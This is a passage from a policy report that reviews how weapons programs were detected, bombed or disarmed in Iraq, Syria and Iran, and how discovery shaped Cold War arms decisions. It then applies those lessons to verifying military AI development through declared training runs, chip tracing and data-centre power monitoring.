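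The National Institute for Public Policy distrusts arms control in general. Its *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) includes a talk whose speaker recommends thanking arms control agreements for their service and discarding them. That distrust shows in the study's account of North Korea, which gives the freeze little credit. It shows less in the chapter on Germany, where there is strong evidence that military threats worked better than anything else. Those threats worked only while the Allies were willing to carry them out.

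CESIM and GCSP (2018), French and Swiss security research centres, put more of the blame on disagreement about the facts and the rules. They say attempts to resolve violations have often failed because governments saw the alleged breach in radically different ways, or because the treaty had loopholes. This explains Sverdlovsk better than a lack of resolve does, at least until Pasechnik defected, but it explains little about Germany in 1926 or North Korea in 1993, where the violations were clear enough.

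The National Institute for Public Policy recommends that future agreements be accompanied by advance planning that identifies likely violations and how to respond to each. It also recommends that a standing "Red Team" look for ways to cheat before negotiators settle the terms. Such a team might have noticed that the INF Treaty let Russia test one missile from two kinds of launcher. The institute concedes that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, although a potential cheat is the one who needs to know about the preparations.

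## What has happened when programs were stopped by force or disarmament?

A government that cannot persuade another to give up a weapons program can bomb the program or force the other government to hand it over to inspectors. Iraq, Syria and Iran have between them experienced both. The cases differ in how much the attackers or inspectors destroyed, how long the delay lasted, what it took to achieve, and how much outsiders could see afterwards.

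### The reactor outside Baghdad

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried to stop the project through diplomacy and leaks to the press. In April 1979 explosions in France damaged the reactor's core before delivery, and assassins killed three people working on the project, probably on Israel's orders, but the work continued. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. Israel lost nobody, but the raid killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

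A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), found that the bombs had destroyed the reactor vessel and control room but had done little damage to many of the underground components. The CIA thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years, but France never did.

How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects the estimates. The last column, added for this report, shows how long Iraq would have needed at each rate to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

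| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | About 4 months |

The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise its figure to 10 kg, but that Iraq could hardly build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. French technicians were always at the reactor and filed daily reports. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, Reiter says, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have needed extra fuel, which France could have refused to send. Unlike most of the exposed programs, Osirak therefore had outsiders who could both see a violation and withhold what the violator needed.

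Drawing on Iraqi sources available after 2003, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on Osirak deepened Iraq's commitment to the bomb and triggered a secret weapons program "that did not previously exist". Before the raid, Iraqi scientists had lacked clear political direction and a suitable site free of inspectors. In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was out of action. Two years after the raid, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq.

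Defenders of the raid reply that it still delayed Iraq's bomb. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that the delay was just long enough to keep Iraq from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspections and sanctions kept it from ever getting one. Tamsett adds that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved much harder. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the new route was slower and more difficult. According to IAEA findings reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq aimed to have its first weapon in 1991 but would probably not have had one made from its own uranium before late 1992. Reiter answers that Iraq would not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had not yet solved several weapon design problems.

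The evidence favours the critics. Israel destroyed a reactor that Iraq probably could not have used to build a bomb, and Iraq then turned to a secret enrichment program that nearly worked. The case for the raid is stronger if one doubts that France would have cut off a customer with so much oil. But even Pollack's version depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which led to the war that stopped the secret program. Israeli planners could not have counted on that invasion. Lewis (2005), an American arms control specialist, would have preferred a reactor under inspection to a hidden enrichment program.

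### A building in the Syrian desert

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that the public learned of the site only because of the raid. Israel had privately shown the United States photographs of what looked like a North Korean reactor. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it because his intelligence agencies could not find the rest of a weapons program. Israel kept quiet about the raid afterward so that President Bashar al-Assad could pretend nothing important had happened and would not have to retaliate. Assad denied having had a reactor and did not retaliate.

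Syria never rebuilt its reactor, which had reportedly not started operating or received any nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, suggests in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that force can end a program if the country lacks the scientists to start again. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) similarly proposes that a state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that can already make its own bomb material may speed up. She expects mixed results for states between these stages. Syria and Iraq fit this pattern, but she counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear programs, the third being the sabotage of a heavy water plant in German-occupied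 Norway. Syria also fell into civil war in 2011, which would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

The raid made it harder to learn what else Syria had. Syria cleared the site and let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008, and they took samples that contained uranium particles (IAEA, 2010). Syria then obstructed the investigation for years. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, but it could not say what three related sites were for (IAEA, 2012). Samples taken there in 2024 contained processed uranium (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, 2025).

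Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government promised the IAEA unrestricted access. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that the government told the agency about a store of nuclear material in July 2026 and that inspectors visited it the following month. Nuclear Engineering International says that the store held debris from the reactor project and several tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, and that Syria disclosed the material after Israel threatened new air strikes. The raid had ended the reactor project but left uranium that inspectors did not see for almost nineteen years.

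### Sixteen attacks

The al-Kibar raid prompted two American political scientists, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, to study earlier attacks. They assembled a data set, described in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), of attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941 and of cases in which governments seriously considered attacking but held back. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, and treats peacetime and wartime attacks separately.

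The peacetime attacks caused little delay. The wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that bombing is more useful than its critics say but less useful than its advocates claim.

However, only two of the 16 attacks took place in peacetime. The finding that such attacks work modestly well therefore rests on al-Kibar, which is fairly clear, and Osirak, which Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer dispute. Attackers also choose their targets. Israel bombed two programs that each depended on a single building, so its results are a poor guide to what bombing would do to a program with many sites.

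Kreps and Fuhrmann also find that attacks have delayed programs most when the attacker struck long before the threat was imminent, but international law offers the least justification for attacking then. Evidence of a weapons program also tends to be weakest at that stage. In 2007, Bush's intelligence agencies could identify a reactor but not a weapons program. By the time they could have found one, the reactor might have been running, and attacking it would have risked spreading radioactive material.

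### Disarming Iraq

The 1991 Gulf War was a much larger test of bombing. American planners began the air campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the limited results mainly to planners' ignorance of the other sites. Iraq had spent ten years learning to hide its program. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment points out that some of the secret work had gone on close to facilities that the IAEA was inspecting.

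After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Sanctions were to remain until Iraq complied. At first Iraq declared very little. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while guards fired over their heads. In September a team found papers on bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that David Kay, who led both teams, later told the US Senate that the nuclear program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

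The inspectors destroyed what they found or watched the Iraqis destroy it. They demolished the main enrichment and weapons buildings and sent the highly enriched uranium fuel from Iraq's research reactors to Russia. They oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq could keep dual-use equipment such as machine tools and fermenters, so the inspectors tagged it, installed cameras and air samplers, and made unannounced visits. This monitoring was meant to catch any attempt to rebuild, including one that used equipment the inspectors had missed. The inspectors could not remove what the scientists knew, and according to an article from the Arms Control Association, there is wide agreement that these scientists would be central to any revival.

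Iraq hid a biological weapons program for four years while inspectors were in the country. In July 1995 it admitted making germ agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons and handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Iraq did not let inspectors back for nearly four years.

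After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched for any remaining weapons. Its main report, published in 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons that year. Iraq had abandoned its biological program by the mid-1990s. Saddam hoped to revive some of this work once sanctions ended, but the group found no formal plan to do so.

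Governments had several reasons to believe that Iraq had not fully disarmed. Iraq had destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and often without keeping records, so it could not account for all of them. It had also lied about its uranium enrichment and biological weapons programs, which made innocent gaps in its records look like more lies. Intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. After 1998 they relied more on defectors, some of whom invented their stories. Saddam wanted Iran to think that he might still have banned weapons, and he saw little reward for proving that he didn't, because American officials had said that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power.

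Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the United States invaded less than four months later. Disarmament had worked better than anyone could prove, but it had required an earlier war, twelve years of sanctions that impoverished the country, and inspectors with extraordinary powers. The invasion and the conflict that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqis.

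### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria gave up a large part of its chemical arsenal without being bombed first. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States blamed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and prepared to strike. Russia, Assad's ally, then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and the United States and Russia agreed on a timetable in September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of agents and ingredients to the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

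The last of the chemicals Syria had declared left the country on 23 June 2014, during its civil war. The crew of the American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Air strikes could not have done this safely, since bombing a store of nerve agent can release it over the people nearby. They would also have missed any store the attackers could not locate, whereas Syria told the inspectors where most of the material was.

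But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and OPCW experts spent years asking about the gaps. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The sarin's chemistry matched that of the stockpile Syria had supposedly surrendered. Government forces had also begun dropping chlorine on rebel areas in 2014. The convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon but not owning it, because people need it to purify water.

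The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after a chlorine attack in Douma. By then the threat of force had lost much of its value, because the 2017 strike was a single night of missiles rather than the potentially decisive campaign Assad had feared in 2013. After Assad's fall, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons, several times the number he had declared. Israel bombed some suspected sites in December 2024 to keep the weapons from whoever took power next. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could spread contamination and destroy evidence.

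Even so, the agreement removed far more of Assad's chemical arsenal than the later strikes did. He gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that he could have used over the following decade, but kept enough knowledge, and apparently enough material, to go on killing people with gas.

### Iran under inspection

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran halted its work on weapons in 2003. CSIS's *Inside Trump's Strike on Iran's Nuclear Program* links this pause to the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq and to Libya's decision to give up its nuclear program. Iran also suspended enrichment during talks with European governments, but it could describe enrichment as civilian, and it started again in 2006. In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed a second plant, buried under a mountain at Fordow.

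The United States and Israel also tried sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, which spin uranium as a gas to enrich it, while showing the operators normal readings. Neither government has admitted making the worm. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Ramberg puts the delay at only months. But the attack killed nobody. IAEA inspectors also kept visiting Natanz, so outsiders could count the machines Iran removed and see it install new ones.

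Under the July 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. It agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily and monitored the supply of centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Critics objected that the limits would expire and that Iran kept its plants and experts. The agreement did pause the program rather than end it, but it lengthened the warning time and made detection more likely.

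Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 anyway and restored American sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. Enriching to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent enrichment. Iran also removed many of the IAEA's cameras. By 2024 American officials thought that it could make enough material for a bomb in a week or two.

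### After the strikes

Iran had hoped that being so close to a bomb would protect it. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that this strategy risked provoking the attack it was supposed to prevent, and did provoke it in June 2025. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. On 21 June the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, its first strikes on Iran's nuclear program, as Just Security's *The Day After U.S. Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) notes.

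The attackers got much of what they wanted. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists and lost no crewed aircraft. The campaign significantly set back the nuclear program, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026). Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, and its missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

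Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in an early American intelligence assessment, to the one or two years that the Pentagon announced in July. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*, published after the first day of Israeli strikes, predicted only a slight and temporary setback. It came out before the American attacks on Fordow, so it probably underestimated the damage. American intelligence had found that Iran was not building a weapon, and the association's fear that the attack would give Iran a stronger reason to start has held up better than its damage estimate.

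Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that bombing Iran would be harder than bombing Osirak or al-Kibar because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret ones, and depended less on foreign suppliers. They overestimated the first difficulty, since the United States and Israel hit every enrichment plant they knew about, but the other two remain. They also thought an attack unlikely because states usually bomb the nuclear sites of countries they have already fought, and Israel and Iran had never openly fought each other. That changed in 2024, when the two countries twice exchanged direct strikes.

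Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed in September to resume some inspections but abandoned the arrangement after UN sanctions returned. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that a new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further attacks on nuclear facilities. By November 2026 inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

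EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the inspectors also cannot establish how much enriched uranium Iran has now or where it is, and that their last estimate, from 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That amount would contain roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The strikes may have buried some of it, and Iran may have moved some before or after them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A state that still had the uranium and a small working plant could finish the enrichment fairly quickly, though it would then have to build the bomb.

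Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up the program "have not thus far succeeded". That fairly describes the program as a whole, although Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium. How long the program is delayed depends largely on what happened to the uranium, and the strikes ended the inspections that could have established this. An attack on a data centre could leave similar doubt about what happened to copies of a model's weights.

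Satellites can still watch the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, and spies may know more than governments have made public. But outsiders learned what Iraq had done after Osirak only when Iraq lost a war ten years later, and they learned of the Syrian uranium only after Assad fell. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the damaged sites. Iran, however, has a military reason to refuse them, because Israel and the United States could also use a truthful account of where the uranium is to choose what to bomb.

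## How does discovery change what rivals do?

Israel bombed what it discovered in Iraq and Syria. More often, a government that discovers a rival's program changes its own, and may build more weapons or fewer. After the United States detected a Soviet atomic test in 1949, it moved towards building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. When it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, its officials found it easier to reject a much larger missile force.

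### Debris over the Pacific

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and tried to keep the test secret. According to Burr (2009), it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work and did not know that the Americans could detect a test from a distance. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris in its filters. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the detection system's previous 111 alerts. On 9 September the CIA director told President Truman about the radioactivity, with an atomic explosion in Asia as his first hypothesis (Burr, 2019).

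More flights and laboratory tests confirmed the Soviet bomb test, and Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

Some American scientists had wanted since the war to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The Soviet test gave them a chance to argue for it. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, sent his fellow commissioners a memorandum urging an intensive effort to build the bomb. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed the memorandum had started the debate.

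McGeorge Bundy, who served as President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructs the rest in The New York Review of Books. At the end of October the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, all hoped that the United States could avoid developing the weapon. The commissioners split three to two against developing it. Truman then asked the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman to advise him, but by 19 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff had largely persuaded him, in a paper, to go ahead. The three advisers met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that he had no choice.

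The detection affected the timing of this decision. Without it, American officials might have gone on believing they had until 1953, and Strauss would have had a weaker case. But historians also point to other causes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days before Truman's decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession influenced that decision, but says it definitely influenced Truman's order for an all-out program six weeks later. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that the hydrogen bomb would have come anyway, because the Soviet Union was already working on one and its eventual success would have set off a crash American program. On this view, the detection only made the American bomb come sooner.

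The United States may not have needed to hurry to build the hydrogen bomb. Bundy cites the physicist Herbert York's finding that it could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still caught up in time, while its much larger stock of atomic bombs protected it. Bundy accepts the technical argument but thinks no president could have survived the political damage of waiting.

Bundy regrets that the United States did not explore another option, which two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had proposed. They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. Nobody could be sure of having a working hydrogen bomb without testing one, so a ban on tests might have held back both countries without any inspectors on Soviet territory. The air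 filters that helped to start the race might have helped to prevent it by detecting violations, but only if someone had offered the Soviet Union a deal. Bundy found no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, or that Truman ever heard of such an option. Whether Stalin would have agreed is unknown.

### The missiles that were not there

By the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", meaning a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting in 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a history published by the CIA, describes how the intelligence agencies had little to base their estimates on besides a few flight tests and rough guesses about factory capacity. In 1960 the US Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961. The Air Force,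 which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, expected about 200. The CIA's figure was in between.

In August 1960 an American CORONA spy satellite returned its first usable photographs, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. But each photograph could rule out missiles only in the area it showed, so to rule out a large force, analysts had to check every area where the Soviet Union might have put missiles. By September 1961 they thought they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, and many suspected sites had turned out to contain no ICBMs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

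That month the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), now in the U.S. State Department's historical records. The higher figure allowed for sites they had not found. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force dissented, putting the current number at about 50 and forecasting about 250. A later estimate, also in those records, put the number of working launchers at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963, so the majority's forecast had been about right.

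Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls that within three or four weeks of taking office, he and his deputy found that the gap was in America's favour.

The correction did not stop the American build-up. In the autumn of 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* credited the Soviet Union with 25 to 50 launchers but still recommended 900 Minuteman missiles in fixed underground launchers by mid-1967, and more later. McNamara (1967) reported in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines.

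Discovery did make it easier to refuse requests for even more missiles. The Air Force had wanted 2,300 fixed Minuteman missiles by 1967. McNamara refused mainly because the services' larger proposed forces would have cost about $10 billion more over five years and destroyed few additional targets. But he also told Kennedy that if the Soviet Union built far more missiles than expected, the United States would "find out about it in time" to respond, and he was expanding the Minuteman factories in case that happened. In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the government's budget director, recommended the first military budget without a further strategic build-up. The first argument he listed in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* was that the intelligence estimates had a solid basis.

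Better intelligence had a limited effect partly because satellites could photograph launchers but could not reveal Soviet plans for 1967. McNamara said in his speech that security meant preparing for the "worst plausible case". The same year he conceded that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about what the Soviet Union planned to build. Another reason was that the services had budgets to defend regardless of what the photographs showed.

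### Whom should the discoverer tell?

In both cases the United States was the first to know and could have kept its discovery secret. Supporters of arms control usually assume that exposing violations strengthens the rules, but Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that it can also encourage other governments to cheat. A neighbour that feels threatened may start a program to defend itself. Other governments may conclude that cheating is common and would bring them less disgrace than they had thought.

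Their model has a violator, an enforcer that discovers the violation, and a third state that does not know about it. If the enforcer can make the violator stop, it should reveal the violation, because the third state then has nothing to fear. If the violator will not stop, the enforcer should still reveal the violation as long as the third state would not copy it. The enforcer should hide the violation only when the violator will continue and the news would lead others to copy it.

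They compare this prediction with American policy towards 13 nuclear programs after 1967, using declassified documents to establish what officials expected at the time.

| | Violator likely to comply | Violator unlikely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Revealed: Algeria, Libya | Revealed: Brazil, Argentina |
| High risk that others would follow | Revealed: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Hidden: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |

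Israel is the main example. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Arab states would seek nuclear weapons or Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries further away would refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 1969 Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep quiet about the arsenal. Brazil seemed just as unlikely to give in to American pressure, but the United States did not hide Brazil's program because Argentina, its main rival, did not feel very threatened.

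The documents on Israel are persuasive evidence of what American officials feared, but they cannot show how many governments would have followed Israel's example. Some of the other cases are less clear. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the United States had several reasons to hide Pakistan's program. South Africa fits the argument poorly because President Carter publicly pressed it over its nuclear program in August 1977.

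Their category of revealed programs also includes some that the United States discussed only in private with other governments. In 1975 the United States discovered that South Korea was seeking a bomb. It did not officially criticise its ally, but it consulted the countries that might sell South Korea nuclear technology, and officials leaked some of the story to newspapers. It also threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and its formal weapons program that December. This case is a good argument for private disclosure, because the United States told the governments that could withhold something South Korea needed without publicly accusing South Korea, which might have alarmed Japan or North Korea. A private approach can also let the violator back down without admitting anything, as Carter wanted for South Africa.

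But secrecy can weaken the pressure on a violator. Governments that do not know about a program cannot cut off trade or refuse to sell equipment for it. Britain and the United States protested only privately to Gorbachev about Soviet biological weapons in 1990, and the program continued. Carnegie and Carson note that when an enforcer hides a program, the violator gains leverage because it can threaten to go public. Hiding some violations also makes the enforcer's silence less reassuring to other governments, which may suspect violations that do not exist and arm against them. Publicity can also help allies act together even when it fails to deter, as happened over Ukraine in 2022.

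Private disclosure therefore seems most useful when a few governments hold most of the leverage and are willing to use it. If they prefer to ignore the violation, as the United States did with Pakistan, keeping it private mainly protects the violator.

### Warning without a limit

Two countries developing powerful AI might agree to tell each other what they are doing without agreeing to stop. Daley calls the benefit of such a bargain "reciprocal warning". In his example, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow the other side to monitor it. Each may train as large a model as it likes, and only an undeclared run breaks the agreement. This should be easier to agree on than a limit on AI capabilities because it restricts both countries less. It still spares them an emergency build-up after a surprise like the Soviet atomic test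 of 1949.

Daley's most important condition is that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become lasting dominance. Suppose Arden is six months ahead of Belmar and both expect Belmar to catch up. Keeping a large training run secret gives Arden a brief advantage, which it values at 5. But a surprise would provoke Belmar into a hurried build-up that Arden would have to match, a loss it puts at 20, so Arden does better by declaring the run.

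Now suppose Arden sees a one-in-ten chance that secrecy would make its lead permanent, and values permanent dominance at 1,000. Secrecy is then worth more than 100 to Arden on average, far more than the build-up would cost. If Arden declared the run, Belmar could use the warning to speed up its own work, steal the weights or sabotage the data centre. Arden would therefore refuse the agreement, although Belmar would welcome it. Daley considers the bargain most plausible when neither side can be certain that a lead will last. The example suggests that uncertainty may not be enough, because a government that values permanent dominance highly enough may refuse the bargain for even a small chance of achieving it.

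Some leaders do talk as if the prize were that large. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Even so, the United States said after Xi's visit in September 2026 that it and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the most advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either side, so she treats them as confidence-building rather than arms control. They fall well short of Daley's bargain, which would require each country to declare its training runs before anything went wrong and to allow access that might reveal other secrets.

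If both governments accepted such access, Belmar would learn what Arden was training and could gain some assurance that Arden was not training something worse. Bombing Arden's data centre would not give Belmar that assurance, just as the strikes on Iran did not show where its uranium is. McNamara could turn down 1,400 extra missiles partly because he expected to see a Soviet build-up in time to respond.

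## How much of a military AI program can outsiders see?

McNamara expected to detect a Soviet build-up in time because missile launchers are large, stay in one place and have only one purpose. Military AI programs offer few signs as clear as these. Outsiders can find large data centres and trace many of the chips inside them, but most of these serve civilian customers. The parts with a clearly military purpose, such as a model trained to attack power grids or the software in a drone, are files, so outsiders can't photograph them.

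### Counting the chips

Chips are the easiest part to trace because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Sales records link these factories to their buyers. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, further work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips, though nothing suggests that one buyer holds them all.

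*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for programs that already exist, but a state that expected others to track its purchases might turn to smugglers or middlemen.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras to check that none leave, and monitor the factories that make new ones. This work could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. As with plutonium, the same percentage error leaves more unaccounted for as the total grows. If Arden's companies own a million chips, a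 1 per cent error in the inventory could miss 10,000 of them, enough to fill a data centre of about 10 MW.

Chips might eventually report their own location. If a server sends a chip a message and receives a signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could send the reply from somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart expect the method to need more secure chips.

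Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show what they are used for. An army that rents its chips, as Arden's did, would not be listed as an owner.

### Data centres and their electricity

A common estimate is that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 MW. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the server ratings behind this estimate and those for newer chips. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the power needed to match the computing speed of 100,000 H100s.

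| Chip | Server rating | Power for 100,000 chips | Power to match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10.2 kW for 8 chips | 128 MW | 128 MW |
| B200 | 14.3 kW for 8 chips | 179 MW | 79 MW |
| GB200 | Just over 6 kW for 4 chips | 150 MW | 66 MW |

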